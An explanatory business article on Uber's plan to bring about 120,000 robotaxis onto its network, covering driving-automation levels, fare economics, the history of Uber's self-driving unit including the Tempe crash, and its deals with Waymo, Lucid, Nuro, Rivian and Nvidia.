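# Uber's plan to put 120,000 robotaxis on its network

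## What robotaxis are and how Uber's business works

Uber Technologies is an American company whose apps connect people who want a ride or a delivery with drivers and couriers, most of whom use their own vehicles. On 5 August 2026 it set out a plan to add large numbers of self-driving cars to that network. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote in *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion "over the coming years" and that its partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles, hardly any of which were on the road yet. The $10 billion covers infrastructure and shares in other companies as well as cars, so it is not the price of the 120,000 vehicles. Self-driving cars were then on the app in 7 cities, and Khosrowshahi expected as many as 15 by the end of the year.

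### Robotaxis and Level 4

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, which riders hail through an app. Uber usually uses the term "autonomous vehicle" (AV), which also covers self-driving trucks and private cars.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard engineers use to grade driving automation, defines levels from 0 to 5 by who does the driving and who deals with problems. Driving means steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, reacting to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. At Levels 1 and 2, the software does part of this while a human does the rest and supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the software does all of it, but a Level 3 system may prompt the person at the wheel to take over, for example at a crash scene it cannot handle. It keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime.

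A Level 4 system cannot count on anyone answering such a request. In SAE International's example, a car that has a system failure in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help, all without a human. It has to manage this only within limits set by its developer, typically a mapped area and certain roads and weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, a plain-language guide from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 4 as doing all the driving "in certain circumstances" and Level 5 as doing it in all circumstances.

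Robotaxi companies count the cities they serve because of the limits on where a Level 4 service can operate. A developer with a working service in Phoenix can't simply launch it in London, where the streets, traffic rules and permits are different. In July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), American vehicles that needed little or no driver were generally confined to specific services in select cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. Uber also offers robotaxi rides in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, using cars from the Chinese developer WeRide.

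Level 4 describes what the system can do, regardless of who is in the car. SAE International reserves the term "driverless operation" for trips on which the car is empty or everyone aboard is only a passenger. Many robotaxi services begin with a safety operator, a trained person who can take control and whom Uber calls a "vehicle operator". The rider may notice little difference, but it matters a lot to the business, because someone must still be paid for every hour the car is out and the developer does not yet trust the system alone with the public. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi described the main milestone as the number of live cities, "both with vehicle operators and then without". A count of Uber's robotaxi cities can therefore include cities that still use operators.

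### Five jobs

A robotaxi service involves five jobs: making the driving system, building the car, owning it, running the fleet from day to day, and finding riders. In an ordinary Uber ride, a carmaker has built the car and Uber finds the rider. The driver drives, pays for the car, and keeps it fuelled, clean and parked. A robotaxi has no driver, so companies have to cover those three jobs, and they do so in different ways.

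| Job | Waymo | Tesla | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the driving system | Yes | Yes | No, but it invests in developers and collects driving data for them |
| Building the car | No, it fits its system to other makers' cars | Yes | No, but it promises orders to carmakers |
| Owning the car | Yes | Yes, and it plans to add customers' cars | Mostly partners so far, with some investment by Uber |
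| Running the fleet | Yes, partly through contractors | Yes | Partly, with fleet companies |
| Finding riders | Its own app, and Uber's in Austin and Atlanta | Its own app | Yes |

Tesla comes closest to doing everything itself. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, buys its cars but controls most of the rest, and it has the money to do so. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a $126 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides*.

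Uber starts with the riders and relies on partners for the driving. In one planned service, Lucid builds the car, Nuro supplies the driving system, and riders book through Uber's app. In August, Khosrowshahi also listed fleet operations, charging, financing, insurance and dealings with regulators among Uber's tasks. A team called AV Labs is deploying hundreds of sensor-equipped vehicles to record driving data for partners, though Khosrowshahi said it is not trying to rebuild the driving system itself.

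A driverless service still employs people to run the fleet. They wash and charge the cars, and SAE International's list of fleet operations also includes checking that each vehicle is fit to go out, giving remote assistance, handling breakdowns and emergencies, and answering to the police while the car is in use. Unlike a driver, one worker may be able to look after several cars at once.

Whether Uber has chosen the right role depends largely on how many good driving systems emerge. Khosrowshahi expects many, and compares the market with artificial intelligence, where observers once expected a single dominant model but several competing ones appeared. If that happens with cars, developers will need riders to keep their vehicles busy, and Uber can supply them. If one or two developers stay far ahead, they can build their own apps and keep the whole fare. Khosrowshahi concedes that the analogy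 is weak in one respect, because a robotaxi is a physical, regulated product that a company has to launch market by market. Uber expects this to make its local experience valuable, but it could equally favour a rich developer that is willing to do the local work itself. Martin Szumski, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, noted in November that Waymo had increasingly entered new American cities alone. Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, treats this as a risk to Uber.

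### Where a fare goes

If a rider pays $20 for a trip with a human driver, Uber records the whole $20 as gross bookings, the total value of what customers pay through its apps. The figure includes the earnings of drivers and merchants but excludes tips (Fortune, 2024). A $3 tip for the driver would leave gross bookings at $20.

Uber then keeps a share as revenue, which analysts call the take rate. In the last quarter of 2025, the take rate was 29.9% for rides and 19.2% for food delivery, according to Google's profile of the company. On the $20 fare, Uber keeps about $6. The other $14, after any taxes and tolls, goes mainly to the driver, who pays for fuel, repairs and the car out of that money. These are averages, and the split on a single trip can be quite different.

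Uber has to pay for insurance, card processing, customer support and its engineers out of the $6, so only part of it is profit. In the second quarter of 2026, its rides business earned an operating income of 7.6% of gross bookings, before subtracting some central costs. That is roughly $1.50 on our $20 trip.

Accounting changes alone can move Uber's take rate. In the second quarter of 2026, Uber reported revenue of $14.2 billion on gross bookings of $58.0 billion, a company-wide take rate of about 24%. A change to its business model in Britain had reduced revenue by $1.1 billion. Uber now subtracts certain payments to British drivers before it reports revenue, instead of counting them as costs, which lowers its revenue but not its profit. Balaji Krishnamurthy, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the take rate for rides had fallen by nearly five percentage points in a year, and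 that the British change accounted for about four of those points.

### Replacing the driver with a car

Drivers and couriers receive more of what Uber's customers pay than any other group, except perhaps restaurants and shops. In the second quarter of 2026, 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned more than $25 billion through the apps. A company might understandably want to avoid that expense, but the saving is easy to overstate.

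A driverless trip has no driver to collect the $14. But the driver also supplied the car, so someone else must now buy, charge, clean, insure and park one. The developer of the driving system wants a share too. How much money remains after these costs is still uncertain and varies by partnership.

Robotaxis also change when costs arise. When demand is low, a human driver can log off, and Uber owes nothing for the idle car, but a robotaxi costs its owner money around the clock. Khosrowshahi said the Lucid car costs $70,000 to $80,000. If a $75,000 car lasts five years, the car alone costs about $41 a day, which is about $4.10 a trip at ten trips a day and $1.40 at thirty. This is why the industry pays attention to utilisation, the number of paid trips per vehicle per day. Khosrowshahi said that robotaxis on Uber often make between the mid-20s and the low 30s.

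High utilisation is hard to keep up because people travel at the same times, so a fleet large enough for Friday night stands idle on Tuesday morning. Uber proposes a hybrid network, in which the app sends either a robotaxi or a human driver, depending on the trip and which is available. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Uber (2025) described this as putting human drivers and autonomous vehicles into "a single marketplace". The robotaxis would stay busy serving the steady demand, and human drivers would cover the peaks and the places where robotaxis cannot yet operate.

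This is probably Uber's best argument against a company that has only robotaxis, and it rests on costs rather than faith in Uber's brand. It assumes that enough drivers will still work Friday nights once robotaxis have taken much of the steady work, but drivers may not stay for the peaks alone. Szumski raises the more immediate problem that some countries are already short of drivers, partly because fuel is expensive. If the shortage lasts, Uber may have to bring in robotaxis faster than it would like, on worse terms.

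If a partner owns the robotaxis, the partner takes the driver's place in splitting fares with Uber, and Uber's business stays much the same. Investors like that business because Uber needs to own few assets. In the year to June 2026, Uber produced $10.1 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and spending on equipment and property), partly because millions of drivers had bought the cars.

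If Uber owns the robotaxis, it can keep more of each fare, but it also has to repay the loans, pay for repairs and bear the risk that a newer model makes the fleet obsolete. Its reported take rate could rise even on trips that lose money, because it would not deduct a driver's share first. Szumski thinks the most desirable arrangement for Uber is a partnership in which others own the cars, but that Waymo's solo launches make it more likely that Uber will have to finance vehicles itself. Uber began investing selectively in vehicles and infrastructure in early 2026 to secure its supply, according to S&P Global (2026). Krishnamurthy has said that Uber is also looking for outside investors to share the cost.

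### Uber's size in late 2026

Uber reported its latest results, for the third quarter, on 4 November 2026. Gross bookings were $59.8 billion, up 20% on a year earlier, and revenue was $14.8 billion, up 10%, according to *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Uber's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Uber counted 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, and 215 million people used its apps in a typical month.

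Carrying passengers is only about half of Uber's business. Delivery bookings grew faster than ride bookings in the quarter and came within $1 billion of them, so Uber would still have a very large business delivering meals and groceries even if the way people hail cars changed completely.

In August Khosrowshahi said robotaxis made up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, and the true share is probably far smaller. Uber expects to have 700 AVs on its network at the end of 2026. If each made 30 trips a day, they would make about 147,000 a week, or roughly one in every 2,000 Uber trips.

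## How Uber built self-driving cars, sold the unit and turned to partners (2015 to mid-2025)

In 2015, Uber set up the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in Pittsburgh to build its own self-driving system, with 40 researchers, many from Carnegie Mellon University. By 2019 the unit had about 1,000 people, according to VentureBeat. Uber traded it for shares in another developer at the end of 2020 and has depended on partners ever since.

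### Why Uber wanted its own driving system

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive until 2017, called self-driving cars "existential" to the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). Uber's main advantage was its huge number of drivers, who kept waiting times short but received most of each fare. A rival with working robotaxis would not need those drivers and might charge much less, and riders could switch to its app in seconds. Kalanick told Business Insider in 2016 that Uber would be finished if another company launched a cheaper self-driving service first.

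Uber's most likely rival was Google, which had invested in Uber in 2013, when Google was working only on self-driving cars and Uber only on ride-hailing. Relations soured in 2015, when it emerged that Google might start its own ride service. David Drummond, a senior executive at Google's parent Alphabet, left Uber's board in 2016, and 9to5Google links his departure to this growing competition.

Kalanick's fear was reasonable, but he assumed that the first company with a working system could spread it quickly. In practice, a Level 4 service grows city by city, which gives a ride-hailing company years to respond. In 2015, few people in the industry expected the expansion to be so slow.

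Uber's research spending on self-driving cars and related projects, including flying cars, rose from $230 million in 2016 to $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018. Cruise, the self-driving arm of General Motors, outspent Uber with $728 million in 2018 and expected to pass $1 billion the next year, Carrier Management (2019) reported.

### The Waymo lawsuit

Uber also tried to catch up by buying Otto, a self-driving truck start-up, in August 2016. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project, had left Google that January to found Otto, and Uber put him in charge of its own self-driving programme.

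Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, at the end of 2016, and Waymo sued Uber two months later. It alleged that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving, including designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also alleged that Uber was using Waymo's trade secrets, which Uber denied. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017, after he declined to cooperate with its investigation.

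The case went to trial in February 2018, and the companies settled within a week. Uber gave Alphabet 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million at the agreed valuation of $72 billion, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its cars. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick the previous August, expressed regret but maintained that no trade secrets had reached Uber, a claim the jury never ruled on. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, and he later received a presidential pardon.

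The settlement let Uber keep developing its own self-driving system and gave Alphabet a slightly larger financial stake in Uber. Five weeks later, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Arizona.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to IEN's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019).

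The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
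|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
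| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not predict her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's type and partly on its previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object, several times as a stationary one. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although safety operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

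The car did not brake hard because Uber had limited how hard it could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond those limits, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, looked for another path and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning when the pause began. Once it ended, the software would brake to the permitted maximum only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

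Removing the pause would not have been enough. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. The car had only 1.2 seconds left, and the software had failed to use the previous four seconds, which would have been more useful.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched off that feature whenever it was driving the car. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

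The last safeguard was the safety operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds and, had she been watching, would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

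The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise still used two. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the footage, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

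This kind of inattention is hard to prevent with rules alone. Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, so people gradually stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber's software relied on a quick human response in situations it could not handle, but Uber had done little to ensure one.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed nine months later, in December 2018, it tested only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. It had fixed the specific faults by removing the pause, leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, and changing the software to remember an object's previous positions. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

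### The sale to Aurora

Uber's official view of robotaxis had changed by April 2019, when it was preparing to list its shares. In its prospectus, Uber predicted "a long period of hybrid autonomy", MediaPost reported, in which self-driving cars would handle particular kinds of trip and human drivers would still serve most customers. If so, Uber could survive without being first. Uber also conceded that rivals, including Waymo, Cruise, Tesla, Zoox and May Mobility, might build better technology, according to 9to5Mac. Waymo, Zoox and May Mobility later became Uber's partners.

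Uber kept developing its own system for the time being. That same month, it raised $1 billion for ATG from outside investors. Toyota and its parts supplier Denso together invested $667 million and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million, at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to the law firm Debevoise (2020). The investors shared the cost, but ATG kept spending at the same rate. It was Uber's second-biggest loss-maker after food delivery, according to Fortune (2020).

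The pandemic made those losses much harder to bear. In the last quarter of 2020, ride bookings were half their level a year earlier. ATG and its sister projects lost $72 million that quarter, down from $130 million a year earlier, according to Uber's February 2021 results. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reported that ATG had been spending roughly $500 million a year and would run out of funds by the end of 2021. SoftBank, the venture capital firm Benchmark and other investors had privately urged Khosrowshahi for months to reconsider.

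On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to hand ATG to Aurora Innovation, a start-up led by Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project. Uber received no cash, although the deal is usually called a sale. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), it would give Aurora the unit and invest $400 million in return for about 26% of Aurora. Uber, ATG's other investors and the employees who moved would together hold about 40%. Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board.

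According to Tech Brew's *Uber divests future tech bets* (2020), the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion and ATG at about $4 billion, 45% less than ATG's 2019 valuation. The ATG figure may be too high, because it is 40% of $10 billion, and that 40% includes the shares Uber bought with its $400 million. ATG brought about 1,200 employees to a company that had 600, according to Crowe's *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (2020).

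Uber and Aurora agreed to work together on launching self-driving cars on Uber's network, and Khosrowshahi said he looked forward to bringing Aurora's system there "in the years ahead". But Aurora (2020) announced at the same time that its first product would be for trucks. By mid-2025, Aurora was running driverless trucks in Texas, and the robotaxis on Uber's app came from other companies.

Nelson Chai, then Uber's finance chief, said that this and other disposals had left "a much more focused and ultimately stronger company". Uber had concluded that it could have self-driving cars on its app without paying for the research if it held shares in a developer and had an agreement to work with it. This idea built on what Uber had said in its prospectus. But Uber was short of money, its investors were impatient and its cars were behind Waymo's, so it's hard to know whether it would have made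 the same choice in a good year.

### Waymo's cars on Uber's app

Uber returned to self-driving cars by working with other companies. In 2022 it published safety guidelines for its self-driving partners. The updated version, *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025), has an appendix on how a partner should progress to driverless operations. In December 2022 Uber started offering rides in Las Vegas in self-driving cars from the developer Motional, with safety operators on board.

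Waymo was the more important partner. The two companies announced an agreement in May 2023, five years after settling their lawsuit, and Waymo's driverless cars appeared on Uber in Phoenix that October. Waymo owned the cars and was responsible for running them. Uber might offer a Waymo to a rider who asked for an ordinary Uber, and the rider could turn it down and wait for a human driver. Waymo also kept offering rides through its own app in Phoenix, so it could find out how many extra riders Uber brought without giving up its own.

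In September 2024 Uber and Waymo announced a closer partnership for Austin and Atlanta. Waymo still supplied the electric Jaguars and their driving system, and handled roadside assistance and some rider support. Uber took on the daily fleet work, such as cleaning, repairs and running the depots, and contracted much of it to Avomo. Uber also used its own software to decide which trips went to Waymo cars. Service began in Austin in March 2025, covering about 37 square miles, and in Atlanta in June, covering about 65.

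Riders in the two cities could not order a Waymo directly. When they requested a standard service such as UberX or Uber Comfort, the app might offer a robotaxi at the same price if the trip lay inside the service area and a vehicle was well placed. They could refuse it, or change a setting to make a match more likely. Before the Austin launch, Uber had also opened an interest list for people who wanted a better chance of getting one, according to its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2024 (Uber, 2025). Uber could thus decide when to offer a robotaxi instead of a human driver, as a hybrid network requires, and riders who wanted a car quickly did not have to choose between the two.

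Under the arrangement, which the companies called exclusive, the public could hail a Waymo in Austin or Atlanta only through Uber. Waymo could still run its own app elsewhere, as it already did in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Uber could offer robotaxi rides in two cities without buying cars or developing a driving system, but the deal gave it no right to Waymo's cars in any other city.

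Uber had already lost a partner within months of announcing a deal. In August 2024 it said that Cruise would put robotaxis on its app the following year. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, and the cars never joined Uber's app.

### The strategy in early 2025

Uber explained its approach to self-driving cars in prepared remarks and a set of slides called the *Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight*, released with its fourth-quarter results on 5 February 2025. Khosrowshahi told investors that the technology was advancing but that turning it into a business would take "significantly longer". He said Uber would be the "indispensable go-to-market partner" for the companies developing it.

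Khosrowshahi argued that robotaxis needed five things before they could spread widely: a much better safety record than human drivers, laws that allowed the service, affordable vehicles made in large numbers, good operations on the ground, and a network that could keep the cars busy as demand rose and fell. Uber could contribute most to operations and the network. It had little control over safety or the cost and supply of vehicles, which depended on developers and carmakers.

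Cost was the largest obstacle. A ride with a human driver cost about $2 a mile, according to Constellation Research's *Uber outlines its autonomous vehicle plan*, and a robotaxi still cost more once its owner paid for the vehicle, sensors, computing, maintenance and fleet management. Finding riders, processing payments and supporting customers added further costs. Kalanick had feared that a rival could undercut Uber by removing the driver, but ten years later doing so had not yet made rides cheaper to provide. That gave Uber time, though the cost of sensors and computers can fall much faster than drivers' pay.

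Investors disagreed about what would happen once it did. Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Uber Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* described the hope that developers would need Uber's riders and the fear that developers would bypass Uber with their own apps. Waymo's behaviour could support either view. By then it relied on Uber in two cities but used its own apps elsewhere, which makes it hard to call Uber "indispensable".

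Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the Uber call that Khosrowshahi's remarks named nine self-driving companies, but only two were highly visible in the United States. If the number stayed at two, both could bargain hard with Uber, so Uber had good reason to help more of them reach the market. That would take money. Uber told investors on the same call that it was investing in the supply of fleets and looking for charging depots to buy. Four years after it paid Aurora to take its self-driving unit, Uber was starting to spend on robotaxis again, but on almost everything except the driving system.

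## The deals behind the $10 billion and the 120,000 vehicles (July 2025 to July 2026)

In July 2025, Uber agreed that it or fleet operators would buy at least 20,000 self-driving SUVs from Lucid, an American maker of luxury electric cars. It reached a similar agreement with Rivian, another American electric carmaker, in March 2026 and enlarged the Lucid order a month later. Fortune (2026) described these orders as a break with Uber's earlier deals, in which the developers of the driving systems owned and ran the cars.

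A carmaker has to spend heavily before it can sell its first robotaxi. It must redesign a car around extra sensors and computers, test it, and buy factory equipment that may have no other use. Uber reduces this risk by promising to buy a set number of vehicles or have others buy them, which is called an offtake commitment. Uber also buys shares in the carmaker, which provides cash long before any cars are ready.

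| Date | Partner | Uber's share purchases | Vehicles | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lucid, with Nuro | $300 million in Lucid, and a separate stake in Nuro | At least 20,000 Lucid Gravity SUVs | San Francisco Bay Area, 2026 |
| March 2026 | Rivian | $300 million at first, and up to $950 million more if Rivian meets its milestones | 10,000 R2 SUVs, with an option to negotiate for up to 40,000 more | San Francisco and Miami, 2028 |
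| April 2026 | Lucid, enlarged | Another $200 million in Lucid | At least 35,000 in total, of which 25,000 are a cheaper model | Production of the cheaper model from late 2028 |

Uber may not own all these cars. IndustryWeek's *Uber, Lucid and Nuro Team Up on Robotaxis* (2025) reported that either Uber or outside fleet partners would own the Lucids, and the Rivian agreement allows the same choice. Investors therefore can't tell from an order for 35,000 cars how many Uber itself will pay for.

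### Lucid and Nuro

Lucid builds the car for the planned Bay Area service, and the Californian developer Nuro supplies the driving system. Uber and Lucid signed their contract on 16 July 2025, and Lucid published it with the confidential parts removed.

Uber first agreed to pay Lucid $300 million for new shares, at the average market price over the previous 30 trading days. Lucid was to use the money to design and build a robotaxi version of its Gravity SUV, and for general corporate purposes. Uber also bought a stake in Nuro. Bloomberg News' *Uber Partners With Lucid, Nuro to Launch Robotaxis in 2026* put each investment in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

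Lucid then builds the modified car, the Gravity Plus, at its factory in Arizona or Saudi Arabia. The car includes the cameras, radars, lidars and computers that a Level 4 system needs, but it can't drive itself until Nuro adds the software. Under the contract, Nuro is not a subcontractor of Lucid, so Uber depends on two suppliers that each control part of the product. If a robotaxi brakes badly, the fault could lie in Lucid's hardware, Nuro's software or the connection between them.

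Once the cars are ready, Uber or a fleet operator it chooses orders them, and Lucid provides repairs and warranty cover under a separate agreement. Uber and its operators promised to take at least 20,000 cars within six years of the start of production, which Lucid hoped would be in late 2026. O'Melveny (2025), the law firm that advised Lucid, described the service as exclusive to Uber's platform.

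Uber's commitment depends on Lucid meeting quality thresholds, delivering on time and continuing to make the ordinary Gravity, which it sells to private buyers and modifies to make the robotaxi. If Lucid stops making the Gravity because too few people buy it, Uber can withdraw when Lucid most needs the order.

Nuro began road tests in December 2025, and Lucid finished delivering the test cars in February. Lucid reported in its first-quarter results that employees of the partner companies were booking test rides through Uber's app by spring. In April, Nuro received a California permit for driverless testing.

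That same month, Uber agreed to invest another $200 million and raised the order to at least 35,000 cars. Lucid (2026) announced a "significant expansion", but the mix of cars also changed. According to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the new contract covers at least 25,000 robotaxis based on its future Midsize model. That leaves 10,000 Gravitys in the total of 35,000, half the original minimum. The first contract allowed later orders to offset part of the original order.

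Uber has good reason to prefer the newer Midsize, which could cost much less than the Gravity even with self-driving equipment added. Khosrowshahi's price of $70,000 to $80,000 for the Lucid robotaxi appears to refer to the Gravity, while Lucid plans to sell the ordinary Midsize, without that equipment, from under $50,000. But Lucid aims to start building the Midsize robotaxi in late 2028, and Uber and its operators then have six years to take their minimum. Five out of every seven cars in the Lucid order therefore cannot arrive before late 2028, and some may not arrive until 2034.

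The order of 35,000 cars over six years averages fewer than 6,000 a year, which would not double Lucid's annual output even on Electrek's (2026) figures. Electrek's estimate that the order would double or triple output therefore looks too high, though the order would still matter a great deal to such a small carmaker.

Uber's Lucid shares have been a poor investment so far. Uber received about 13.7 million shares for its first $300 million, according to Lucid (2026), or $21.87 each. In April it paid $8.32 each for another 24 million. At that price, its whole holding was worth about $314 million, well below the $500 million it had paid. Uber had agreed to keep each batch for 18 months, so it could not sell when the price fell.

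After the April purchase, Uber owned more than a tenth of Lucid. Lucid's majority shareholder, an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), can outvote Uber, though Uber's stake gives it significant influence according to Electrek. PIF is also a large shareholder in Uber and has a representative on its board. In August, Khosrowshahi told Uber's investors that PIF's backing would help Lucid deliver its cars. He may well be right, since PIF has lent Lucid large sums. But because PIF has interests in both companies, Uber's order is weaker evidence of Lucid's prospects than an order from an unconnected customer would be.

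PIF also got better protection than Uber in the April financing. Uber bought ordinary shares, while PIF invested $550 million in preferred shares, which earn 9% a year and rank ahead of ordinary shares if Lucid fails.

Krishnamurthy, Uber's finance chief, has said that for every dollar Uber invests, its partners have raised $2.50 from other investors. The April financing roughly fits that ratio, but PIF already controlled Lucid and would probably have supported it even without Uber. If Uber counts money that would have come anyway, the ratio overstates how much new investment its backing attracts.

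### Rivian

Rivian plans to make the car, the driving system and the computer chips that run it. Its robotaxi will be a version of the R2, a mid-size SUV that it began delivering to private buyers in 2026.

When the companies signed on 18 March 2026, the driving system was still a plan. Fortune noted that Rivian said in its filing that it "intends to develop" a Level 4 system. Rivian and its suppliers also had to buy the equipment to make the robotaxis. Uber and Rivian said that the R2 would get new sensors and computers in late 2026, including 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. Rivian wants to use data from its customers' cars to improve the software before launching robotaxis in 2028.

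Uber made most of its investment in Rivian conditional on this work. Under the terms in Rivian's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Uber buys $300 million of shares once regulators approve, and up to $950 million more as Rivian reaches four further milestones. Some of these require Rivian to prove the quality of its driving system. The milestones have deadlines, so Uber can avoid paying the rest if Rivian develops the system too slowly.

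Rivian will sell the later shares at their average price over the 30 trading days before it reaches each milestone. If early successes push up the share price, Uber will get fewer shares for its money. Uber gives up some possible profit to see results before paying, which seems sensible given its experience with Lucid.

Uber can also take warrants instead of shares, paying almost the full share price upfront and a tenth of a cent later to turn each warrant into a share. This lets Uber invest without immediately becoming a larger shareholder. Under the agreement, Uber can't use the warrants to raise its holding above a set limit, which can be no higher than 19.99%.

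Uber has also guaranteed that it will buy a minimum number of cars, and it will pay Rivian a licence fee for the driving software. The companies expect Uber or its fleet partners to buy 10,000 cars in the first phase, though the guaranteed minimum may be different. Rivian cannot offer certain other customers lower prices on a set number of vehicles, and the companies will negotiate prices for the next phase after Rivian meets one of its milestones.

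The headline figure in the Rivian announcement is up to 50,000 cars, made up of a first 10,000 and an option to negotiate the purchase of up to 40,000 more from 2030. The companies have not yet agreed on a price or a firm order for those 40,000. S&P Global Mobility describes an order that could grow to 40,000 in total, but the companies' announcement counts the 40,000 separately from the first 10,000. If Rivian reaches every milestone, the partners expect to have "thousands" of driverless R2s in 25 cities across the United States, Canada and Europe by the end of 2031.

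In return for Uber's support, Rivian may not sell cars with its Level 4 system to Uber's direct competitors for a set period. Uber also gets a head start in each city where the partners launch. The agreement lasts ten years, but either company can leave if the other commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 90 days, or if a direct competitor acquires the other.

The deal also made Rivian's near-term finances look worse. Rivian had forecast a profit before interest, tax and depreciation in 2027, but it dropped that forecast because it would spend more on self-driving research. Fortune suggested that Rivian was using Uber's cash and orders to help fund this research.

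Uber takes different risks in the two deals. The first requires both Lucid and Nuro to succeed and their products to work together. But if one of them failed, Uber could in principle put Nuro's system in another car, or another developer's system in Lucid's, although this would take time and money. Rivian designs its software for its own cars, so if Rivian failed, Uber could lose the car and the software at once. Khosrowshahi sees Rivian's control of the whole product as a strength, and it does let one company change the brakes, sensors and software together without negotiating with a partner.

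Uber's payment terms match each project's progress. It has invested $500 million in Lucid, whose cars are already testing Nuro's system, but is risking only $300 million on Rivian until Rivian shows better evidence of progress.

### Nvidia's 100,000 vehicles

In October 2025, Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan for a fleet that would start growing in 2027 and reach 100,000 vehicles over time. That number is an aim rather than a firm order. S&P Global Mobility later wrote that Uber intends to reach it by 2027, but the announcement gave 2027 only as the year the expansion should begin.

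Nvidia offers carmakers a standard design called Hyperion, which specifies the computers and sensors a car needs for Level 4 driving, and is developing driving software that could run on any car with this design. It doesn't build cars, so it couldn't have filled an order for 100,000 of them. Uber hopes that many carmakers will adopt Hyperion, so that fleets, and even private owners, can add suitable cars to its network. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, is due to supply an initial 5,000 cars.

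Khosrowshahi's comments a few days after the announcement support this reading. In Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked when the 100,000 vehicles would arrive and who would own them. Khosrowshahi gave no date and mentioned no order of that size. He said Uber could use its own money early on to show that robotaxi fleets can cover their costs. He expected outside investors to own the fleets eventually, much as property funds own hotels that other companies run.

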